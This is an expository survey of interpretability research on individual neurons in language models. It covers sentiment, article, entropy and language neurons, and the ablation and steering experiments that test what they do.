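Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked whether a classifier needs the cell at all. They deleted it from the classifier's input, retrained the classifier and compared the accuracy (in per cent) on four collections of reviews:

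| cells available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| all but the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. Some other cells, each used alone, did nearly as well as the sentiment neuron, and when Donnelly and Roegiest drew 1,000 random sets of 100 cells, most sets did better than it.

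This result refutes the idea that one cell holds nearly all the network's information about sentiment. The cell is still unusual, since it took about 100 random cells to match it. The evidence shows that the cell can control the tone of a review, but not that the tone would drift without it. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the cell only from the classifier's input, and neither team switched it off in the network and then generated text.

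Radford and colleagues observed that the sentiment neuron follows the sentiment of the passage being read rather than that of the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest found the same weakness in the network's final memory as a whole. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review in the Stanford collection, the accuracy of the classifier that used all of this memory fell from 91.76% to 52.17%.

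Nobody knows why sentiment ended up in one neuron. Radford and colleagues guess that sentiment is unusually useful for predicting reviews, or that the network's update rule, which acts on each neuron separately, favours features that line up with single neurons. The second guess is an early form of the privileged-basis argument. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network and got another sentiment neuron, with the opposite sign, so the result was not a fluke of one training run.

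### The " an" neuron

The cleanest early case in a transformer came out of a 48-hour hackathon in 2023. The winning entry asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" when it has not yet written the next word. (In GPT-2 these are the tokens " a" and " an", with the space included.)

Even finding a suitable prompt was hard, because GPT-2 rarely makes " an" its first choice. The team gave up on the small version of the model and moved to GPT-2 Large, where a prompt that broke off just before somebody picked an apple gave " an" a probability of 64%. Changing the apple to a lemon switched the prediction to " a". The two prompts formed a minimal pair, and the team used them for activation patching. They ran the model on the lemon prompt, inserted one component's activation from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original preference came back:

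recovery = (patched − lemon) / (apple − lemon)

Each term is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". Inserting the whole output of the MLP in layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference. Inserting only the activation of neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%, so the layer's other 5,119 neurons contributed about zero on net.

The model's weights were consistent with this result. Neuron 892's output vector had a larger dot product with " an" than with any unrelated token, and no other neuron in the model matched " an" as well. The team then ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. The relationship was noisy at lower activations, possibly because several other neurons also promote " an".

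Readers of the write-up raised good objections. One asked whether the team had tried many simple word choices and reported the one that worked. The team replied that "a" and "an" was the first pair they looked at. They conceded that patching could show the neuron's importance only for that prompt, which is why they had added evidence from the weights and a larger body of text. Another reader pointed out that the token the neuron promotes, " an", is not always the article, because it can also begin a longer word such as "antagonist". A third questioned the use of dot products, which depend on the length of the neuron's output vector, because that length means little unless we also know how strongly the neuron tends to fire.

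Patching also left half of the preference unaccounted for. The team guessed that a later layer might be adding " a" back on the lemon prompt. They restored the neuron's activation rather than removing it, so they did not measure how often the model would stop predicting " an" without it.

The neuron seems at least partly to amplify a choice that earlier components have begun to make, and it probably does not itself work out whether the next word starts with a vowel. Patching suggested that attention in layer 26 brings in the information about the apple, and the neuron's input vector, like its output vector, points towards " an". *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes a way to trace these earlier steps for any neuron that promotes a particular next token. If an attention head's output has a large dot product with the neuron's input vector, the head is helping to activate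 the neuron. Comparing prompts where this happens with prompts where it does not, which the study did using GPT-4, can then show which contexts the head responds to.

The hackathon team also looked for more neurons like this one, with less clear results. A neuron in layer 28 that matched " though" also promoted " however". They then searched for neurons and tokens that matched each other and little else. For the five best pairs, the neuron's activation tracked how often the model predicted the token. The best pair was a neuron in layer 33 and the token "i".

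### Neurons that adjust confidence

A neuron can also have a precise job unrelated to any word or topic. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found one by looking at the size of neurons' weights. Training penalises large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron that keeps them must improve the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty. Most of the neurons with the largest weights fired only on the marker that begins a text. But one neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model had the fifteenth-largest weights and almost no direct effect on any logit. This was puzzling because a neuron in the last layer has no later layers to act through.

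What remains is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron works by making the stream larger. When they forced its activation up, the divisor rose sharply and the model became less certain, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They called it an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

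H = −Σ p log p

It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads over more of them.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how a neuron can enlarge the residual stream without changing the logits directly. The stream in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and a vector in about a dozen directions has practically no effect on any logit when the unembedding is applied. Such a vector still adds to the size of the stream, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

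Suppose the stream has size 8, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 6 at right angles to it, in the ignored directions. The new size is √(64 + 36) = 10, so every logit shrinks to 8/10 of its old value. With only three possible next tokens, the effect would be:

| | logits | probabilities | entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron off | 5, 3, 1 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.44 |
| neuron on | 4, 2.4, 0.8 | 80%, 16%, 3% | 0.58 |

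The order of the tokens stays the same and only the confidence falls.

To test this on real text, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons, once letting the normalisation respond and once holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons. These six act mainly through the rescaling that complicates the measurement of other neurons, so they would have seemed useless in an experiment that looked only at direct effects.

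*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a better test because it removes the proposed mechanism, layer normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model adapted to run without layer normalisation, ablating them changed neither entropy nor loss.

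Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small reduces the penalty for the model's occasional confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues tested it by resetting its activation to its average whenever it rose above that level. The model then did slightly better on tokens it was already predicting correctly and much worse where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the penalty for that mistake.

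The neuron matters most in repeated text, where the model can copy what came before and predicts with high confidence. When the researchers gave the model the same 100 tokens twice and limited the neuron's activation during the second pass, entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling three of the attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its first-pass level. This account is unusually complete because it covers what activates the neuron, what the neuron writes and how that changes the output.

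Normalisation explains about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, which the simple mechanism does not predict.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons that change a model's confidence, called token-frequency neurons, which act directly on the logits. When a model has little to go on, it can sensibly fall back on predicting each token about as often as it occurs in general. Token-frequency neurons move the output towards or away from this fallback by raising or lowering each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet this moves the output towards the fallback and makes the model less confident.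 The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often relative to their frequency.

### How many neurons recur in separately trained models

If a neuron's job reflects something about language, and not an accident of one training run, a similar neuron should appear when the same kind of model is trained again. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea to look for interpretable neurons without deciding in advance what they should do. They took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, ran 100 million tokens through each, and compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. For each neuron they calculated

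excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among its neurons − best match among its rotated axes)

The rotated axes are random mixtures of a layer's neurons. Subtracting the similarity measured along them removes what would exist even if single neurons were no different from random mixtures.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) scored above 0.5, the threshold for calling a neuron universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Many in the first two layers fired on one particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a dedicated neuron. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to places in Canada or Japan.

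In the later layers, nearly all the universal neurons raised or lowered the logits of a recognisable set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Those that lowered logits clustered at the very end of the model and fired more often when the next token did belong to the set. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons reduce overconfidence when a token from the set, such as a year, is plausible but not certain.

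Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentages as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a model does. I would not conclude that from these numbers alone, because a neuron can have a clear job in one model even if a second model divides the same work differently.

 The measure also compares only when neurons fire, not what they write, and the researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold has no principled basis.

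Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 Small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of those universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little.

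The second half of that result is hard to believe as stated. It would mean that a model can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with almost no noticeable harm, whereas inneratom-ai found that even the Gemma 3 model with the lowest requirement needs over a fifth of its neurons on each token. The damage from removing the universal neurons was also concentrated in the first layer, which is known to be fragile. The earlier work on Rosetta neurons is better evidence that recurring neurons matter more than others, because it drew its controls from the same layers.

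### A broad function takes thousands of neurons

The jobs described so far are narrow. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons with a much broader job, determining whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences in which the next word's part of speech was predictable. For each sentence, they estimated every neuron's contribution to the prediction and kept the top 5% in each layer. They then selected the neurons kept most often for each part of speech and dropped those kept about equally often for all four.

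This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total, spread over all 32 layers. The researchers disabled them all at once and counted how often the next word changed its part of speech:

| original next word | selected neurons disabled | random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

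The gap is large, but random neurons are a weak control here too, because Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose the tested neurons partly for their strong influence on the output. A fairer control would use equally influential neurons that show no preference for a part of speech. The measure also counts any change of category, so a model that had started producing nonsense would score highly. Because the researchers disabled the neurons for all four categories together, the experiment cannot show that the "verb" neurons matter more for verbs than for nouns.

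Even if the set specialises in grammar, its neurons need not each have a job, though some may do something specific and nameable. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a candidate in the last layer of Gemma 2B. Among the study's sentences, this neuron is active only on those with plural subjects. Its gate reads the output of one attention head, which gives a negative value for singular subjects and keeps the neuron nearly off. Plural subjects are a narrow enough category for one neuron to track, but verbs may be too broad.

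### Were the clean cases picked for being clean?

Most of the well-understood neurons are in a model's first layers, where they respond to particular tokens, or in its last layers, where they change the logits of particular tokens or of all tokens at once. Neurons in these layers may have simpler jobs, but the tools also work best there, because a researcher can compare a neuron's vectors directly with the vocabulary. A neuron in the middle of a model may read signals that earlier layers computed and write signals that only later layers use, and these signals don't have to correspond to words.

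Researchers picked out these neurons because they were unusual in some way, so they may not be typical. The sentiment neuron stood out for its weight in a classifier, the " an" neuron for its effect on one prompt, the "i" neuron for its match with one token, and the first entropy neuron for having large weights but tiny direct effects. GPT-2 Large has more than 180,000 neurons, so the five best matches between a neuron and a token would probably look impressive even if the typical neuron had no single clear function. The " though" neuron, which the team tried before they tightened their search, is an example of what a less selective method finds.

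A fixed selection rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) picked at least 100 neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small because the surrounding text strongly affected them, whether or not their behaviour made sense. He then listed the tokens that most raised or lowered each one's activation. One neuron separated British and Commonwealth English ("favour", "colour", "London") from American English ("favor", "color", "Texas"), and most of the others also seemed to respond to a recognisable property of the text. But sensitivity to context is an unusual trait, the judgement of what counts as recognisable was informal, and the lists show only which inputs affect the neurons. The universal neurons raise the same problem, because Gurnee and colleagues selected for recurrence in the hope of finding interpretable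 neurons.

To estimate how many neurons have a clear job, researchers would have to pick neurons at random, describe each one, test the descriptions and count the failures. Even this method could miss some. Anyone who judged the entropy neurons by the topics of the texts that activate them, or by their direct effect on the logits, would have concluded that they had no function. Researchers found their job only because they asked why a neuron that seemed to do nothing had such large weights.

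## Can removing neurons change the output language?

Getting a model to answer in a different language has taken whole sets of neurons, and in most of these experiments researchers forced the neurons to new values instead of removing them. Removing a single neuron can still make some small models noticeably worse at predicting French or German text, even though a language is a broad category and other broad categories, such as "verb", seem to involve thousands of neurons.

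### One neuron for French, one for German

Before the work on universal neurons, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that recognise a language. They averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament's multilingual proceedings, then trained classifiers that had to identify French using one neuron alone. In the Pythia models they found neurons that were active almost only on French. They set one such neuron to zero at every token and measured the loss:

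| model | neurons in the model | rise in loss on French |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 12,000 | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | about 524,000 | 0.2% |

The loss on other kinds of text barely changed. An 8% rise is a lot for one neuron. If the loss on French were 3, it would rise to 3.24, and perplexity would rise from 20.1 to 25.5. In the larger model, perplexity would rise only to 20.2. The experiment doesn't show why the effect shrinks. The larger model may spread the same function across more neurons, or its later layers may compensate better for the missing neuron.

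Gurnee and colleagues believe the French neuron is monosemantic but stress how hard this is to prove. The neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and it might respond to something too rare for any sample of text to reveal.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a German-detecting neuron in Pythia-70M (layer 3, neuron 669). It separated German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of German text that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are German, and a perfect score is 1. When the researchers held the neuron at its average activation on English text, the model's loss on German text rose by over 10%. They give no matching figure for English, but the change should have little effect there, because the fixed value is close to the neuron's usual activation.

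A neuron could detect German well without being important to the model. During training, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on either language. Neuron 669 became a good detector long before the rest of the model learned to depend on it. Its F1 was already 0.9 at checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German by only 0.4%.

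### How later neurons use the signal

Neuron 669 affects the output in two ways. Its output vector directly raises the logits of common German words, while leaving common English words almost unchanged. It also signals to later layers that the text is German, which changes how they respond to the most recent tokens. Quirke and colleagues found late neurons that detect short sequences common in German and promote the token that usually comes next, but only if neuron 669 is active.

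As a toy example, suppose a later neuron has a fixed offset of −3, and receives +2 when the recent tokens match its sequence and another +2 when the German neuron is active.

| recent tokens match | German neuron active | total input | activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | −1 | 0 |
| no | yes | −1 | 0 |
| no | no | −3 | 0 |

Switching off the German neuron also stops the later neuron from activating, even though the recent tokens are the same. The real sequence detectors did not correspond to single neurons, so the later neuron in the table represents a combination of several neurons.

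To test this, the researchers joined 20 common German tokens at random and added a three-token sequence. Ablating neuron 669 more than doubled the loss on the last token, almost entirely through its effect on later layers. The researchers had selected sequences for which the neuron mattered, so an increase this large isn't typical of German text.

A language signal is useful because the same token can have different likely continuations in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues found a comparable neuron in Pythia-1B that fires on "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the signal stops sequence detectors from firing by mistake on unrelated text. But the model could already predict the German sequences before it connected them to neuron 669, and its predictions hardly improved afterwards, so Quirke and colleagues leave open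 why the connection forms.

Both teams measured how well the model predicted existing text. Neither tested whether removing the neuron would make the model write in another language. There is little reason to expect that, because the preceding words are still German and other components can still use them.

### Finding sets of language neurons

Larger models have many neurons that favour one language, and the usual way to find them is language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the method and ran it on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For each neuron, they calculated:

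p(k) = share of tokens in language k on which the neuron is active

q(k) = p(k) / (sum of p over all the languages)

LAPE = −Σ q(k) log q(k)

This is the entropy formula from the account of confidence neurons, applied to languages instead of tokens. A low score means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages. Here are four invented neurons and three languages:

| neuron | active on French | active on Spanish | active on English | q | LAPE |
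|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.74 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

Neuron B gets as good a score as neuron A, although it hardly ever fires. As *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, inactive neurons get low scores trivially, so the method also needs a minimum level of activity. Tang and colleagues set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this meant a neuron had to be active on at least 51.5% of tokens in at least one language. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

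Neuron C gets the lowest score of the four, but it fires equally on French and Spanish. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts such a neuron as specific to every language that shares it. The name "language-specific neuron" is therefore inaccurate for some of the neurons LAPE selects. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also uses LAPE but calls the neurons "language-associated", which is more accurate.

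In gated models, Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its gate is positive, regardless of the sign of its up-projection value. LAPE therefore also fails to distinguish a neuron that adds its output vector on half of French tokens and subtracts it on the rest from one that always adds it.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, instead treated each neuron as a classifier. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged every neuron's activation over each text. To find French neurons, they ranked all 3,000 texts by each neuron's average activation and calculated the ranking's average precision, which measures how consistently the French texts come near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.17. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and the 1,000 lowest-scoring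 ones, whose activation tends to drop on French. LAPE would miss a neuron that is inactive only on French, because that neuron's activity is spread evenly over the other languages.

Kojima and colleagues count more than the MLP's hidden units as neurons. They count 1,359,872 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is exactly the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in its layers, including the attention matrices. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 in the same model.

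### What happens when the whole set is removed

In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language neurons out of 2.29 million. They set those for one language at a time to zero, asked the model open-ended questions in several languages, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10:

| neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
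| none | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Performance in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons made little difference. But removing the Spanish neurons reduced performance in French almost as much as removing the French ones did. Removing the Chinese neurons also reduced performance in Japanese, and vice versa. About a quarter of the neurons for these two languages overlapped, probably because the languages share many characters.

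These grades measure quality, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed language. In one example, the researchers set the model's Simplified Chinese neurons to zero and asked it in Simplified Chinese to describe the view from the top of Mount Everest. This disrupted the script of the answer more than its language. The answer began in Traditional Chinese, repeated the sentence in English, then went back to Traditional Chinese with Latin letters inside the mountain's name.

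LAPE found only 836 neurons for English in this model, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer neurons for English because English dominated its training. LAPE may also undercount them. If the model uses the same neurons for English and for much of its work in other languages, those neurons fire on text in every language, and LAPE can't pick them out, however important they are for English.

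### When zero is not enough

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, asked which language a model turns to when its usual one is unavailable. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 70 questions in English and suppressed the neurons of one widely used language after another. Setting the neurons to 0 did not have the effect they wanted, so they used −1. In Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, no value from 0 to −2 was enough, and they used −2.5. Llama 3.1 then answered as follows:

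| languages suppressed so far | languages that appeared instead |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted throughout. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of languages.

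These interventions are steering rather than ablation, because fixing a neuron at a negative value changes what it contributes instead of removing its contribution. The hypothetical French neuron used earlier to explain ablation adds 0.2 to the logit of "maison" per unit of activation. Setting its activation to 0 adds nothing to the logit, while setting it to −1 lowers the logit by 0.2. These effects add up when many neurons are fixed at every token.

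In a gated model, a neuron may even be unable to reach −1 in normal use. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so if the researchers overwrote its output, which LAPE is based on, they used a value the neuron can never produce. The neuron would then write in the opposite direction to the one it writes in when its gate is open. So the experiment shows which languages the model switches to when pushed away from English, but not that it needs its English neurons to write English.

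The failure at zero is less surprising given how few English neurons LAPE finds. Even with the loosest cut-off, Gurgurov and colleagues identified only 151 English neurons in Llama 3.1, compared with 1,786 French ones.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also argue that zero is not a true "off" setting. They report that zeroing language neurons raised perplexity but did little harm to task performance. Their results support the second claim for XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where Llama 3.1 lost at most 1.5 percentage points. But on questions about a passage, zeroing the neurons chosen by LAPE cut the share of exactly correct answers from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese.

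Zeroing also helped change the output language when Gurgurov and colleagues combined it with boosting the target language's neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in 21 languages, and tried to make it answer in a different one. Adding the target language's average activations to that language's neurons worked 43.3% of the time at best. Also zeroing the neurons of the question's language raised this by about 12 percentage points, to 55.4%, although six short questions are a narrow test.

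### Forcing a language on

Kojima and colleagues also forced neurons on, holding their 2,000 selected neurons at the median activation for a target language while the model wrote without a prompt. Averaged over the target languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 12.3% to 92.7% in a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, but only from 14.5% to 35.7% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Neurons whose activation drops on the target language could matter more than those whose activation rises. With Chinese as the target in BLOOM, holding the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons (those that drop) at their medians produced Chinese 89% of the time, compared with 1% for the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons (those that rise).

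The effect depended heavily on the prompt. When Kojima and colleagues asked Llama 2 to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, forcing the Spanish neurons raised the share of Spanish answers from 4% to 77%. When the prompt asked for German, the same intervention produced Spanish only 1% of the time. In one exception, forcing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time even though the prompt asked for Japanese.

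Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested whether the same method helps when models have been trained to follow instructions and the prompt names the desired language, as is usually the case with chatbots. They used four models, six languages and two tasks, and report that the intervention reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83% on average. The changes they list for the 48 combinations of model, language and task average about 2.5 percentage points, but over two thirds of the total comes from one model, BLOOMZ, in Japanese. The typical benefit is small by either figure, and some results got worse. When BLOOMZ summarised news in Indonesian, for example, the intervention raised the share of answers in the wrong language from 13% to 34%.

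Xie and colleagues also found why the intervention so often failed. It usually raised the probability of tokens in the right language, but not enough to make one of them the most probable. Since the model always wrote its most probable token, the answer stayed in the wrong language.

### Are language neurons only about language?

The intervention also changed the content of the models' answers. Xie and colleagues compared answers from before and after the intervention using a score that measures similarity of meaning, even across languages. When Llama 3 8B was given questions in Japanese, 84% of its answers stayed in the same language, but the content score changed noticeably for 37%, about equally often for better and for worse. If the neurons controlled only the language, the content should have changed much less often.

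Mondal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tried to use language neurons to transfer a skill from one language to another. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in languages such as Hindi while holding the Hindi neurons at typical values for Hindi text. This did not consistently improve performance and sometimes made it much worse. Holding the Chinese neurons chosen by LAPE at their average for Chinese text cut Llama 3.1's share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%. Mondal and colleagues attribute the failure to polysemanticity, meaning that the neurons also carry information the task needs, which a fixed value overwrites.

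The method of intervention matters. Gurgurov and colleagues added the average activation to the neuron's own activation instead of replacing it, which preserves the neuron's variation from token to token. They report modest gains or no change for most language pairs, and some losses. However, they did not train the models on the tasks first.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture from language. They collected 85.2 million tokens of text associated with six cultures, including proverbs, survey answers about values and descriptions of social norms. They applied the LAPE formula to cultures instead of languages, then excluded every neuron that LAPE had already identified for the matching language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing only these neurons raised perplexity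 about 76% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons, and text from other cultures was largely unaffected.

This is evidence that different neurons respond to a language and to texts about the associated culture, but the separation is less clean than it appears from the numbers. The language list has an arbitrary cut-off, so a neuron that just misses it counts as purely cultural. The two lists also come from different kinds of text. A neuron that responds to informal German would probably not stand out in Wikipedia articles but might in the cultural collection. Because the researchers measured only perplexity, the experiment doesn't show whether a model without these neurons would lose its knowledge of German customs or only get worse at predicting German sayings.

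### Removing the neurons behind a wrong switch

The best evidence that removal alone can change the output language comes from models that answer in the wrong one, a fault called language confusion. Llama 3 8B, for example, often starts to answer in English when the user has written in another language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) traces the fault to the token where the wrong language begins. Replacing that one token with the one chosen by a version of the model trained on more languages raised the share of lines in the right language from 39.9% to 73.3%.

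They then looked for neurons that pushed the model towards the switch. Each neuron's score was the amount by which its output raised the log probability of the chosen token:

importance = log p(token, with the neuron's output) − log p(token, without it)

Most of the important neurons were in the last layers. But a neuron can be important at that moment because the model needs it to write anything at all. To avoid such neurons, Nie and colleagues calculated the same scores in the multilingual version, which rarely makes the mistake, and chose the 100 neurons whose importance had fallen most. They set these to zero while the original model wrote, and compared the result with two simpler ways of choosing 100 neurons:

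| neurons set to zero | lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| none | 35.7% |
| most often among the important ones | 35.8% |
| highest total importance | 67.1% |
| largest fall in importance | 77.8% |

One hundred neurons are about 0.02% of the model's total. The improvement was largest in Chinese, from 24% to 89%, and smallest in Korean, from 23.5% to 40%. The model kept nearly all its accuracy on two other multilingual tests, and its text became slightly more fluent by an automatic measure. Zeroing the 100 most frequently important neurons did not fix the fault, which is a useful control because it shows that zeroing just any 100 influential neurons is not enough.

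This works because Llama 3 can already write in the other languages, so the intervention only has to change which one it uses. A small change at the first token can determine the language, and the words that follow then reinforce it. In principle, removing a single neuron could change the language on a prompt where two languages are almost equally likely, but none of the experiments described here shows this in a large model. The single-neuron tests measured only loss, which rose by just 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. A good test would be to zero each of Nie and colleagues' 100 neurons alone and count how often the answer changes language.

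## Why can removing a few neurons leave only symbols?

Zeroing a hundred well-chosen neurons can change the language that Llama 3 8B writes in while its sentences stay fluent. But when Qin and colleagues zeroed just seven units in Llama-3.3-70B, the model produced a row of backslashes in response to both "What is the capital of France?" and "What is 2 + 2?" These units probably keep the model's internal values within the range that later layers need, whatever the text is about, rather than being responsible for language itself.

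### Finding the critical units

Qin and colleagues first ranked every unit by how strongly it reacted to noise. They took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its token vectors 100 times, and calculated for each unit:

importance = average of |output on the clean passage − output on the noisy passage|

They then zeroed the top unit, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. They call the units in the final set "critical neurons". Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the set contained between 3 and 45 units, and no more than 13 in all but three models. On a larger collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity changed as follows:

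| model | units zeroed | perplexity before | perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. With a perplexity of 3.86 million, Llama-3.3-70B concentrates its probability on wrong tokens and typically gives the correct one about a thirtieth of the probability that uniform guessing would. Qwen2.5-32B is badly damaged but still predicts far better than uniform guessing.

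The nonsense differed between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B also produced backslashes, while Qwen2.5-72B produced a mixture of Chinese characters, brackets and fragments of code. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B produced no symbols and instead repeated "etto" or "oming".

In three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores on seven benchmarks fell to exactly zero. One of these benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten options per question, so random guessing would get about a tenth of the answers right. The models must therefore have stopped producing answers that the grading program could read, so the zeros don't show whether they had lost the knowledge.

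The breakdown was sudden. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and recorded the probability of "Paris" as they zeroed its three critical units:

| units zeroed | probability of "Paris" | rank among all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0.738 | 1 |
| two | 0.457 | 1 |
| three | 0.000005 | 30,698 |

Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B. Zeroing any one unit raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. An experiment that ablated one unit at a time would have missed all of them. Qin and colleagues infer that the units form a tightly coupled circuit. Alternatively, each unit may be able to do the same job alone, so that the model fails only when all four are zeroed.

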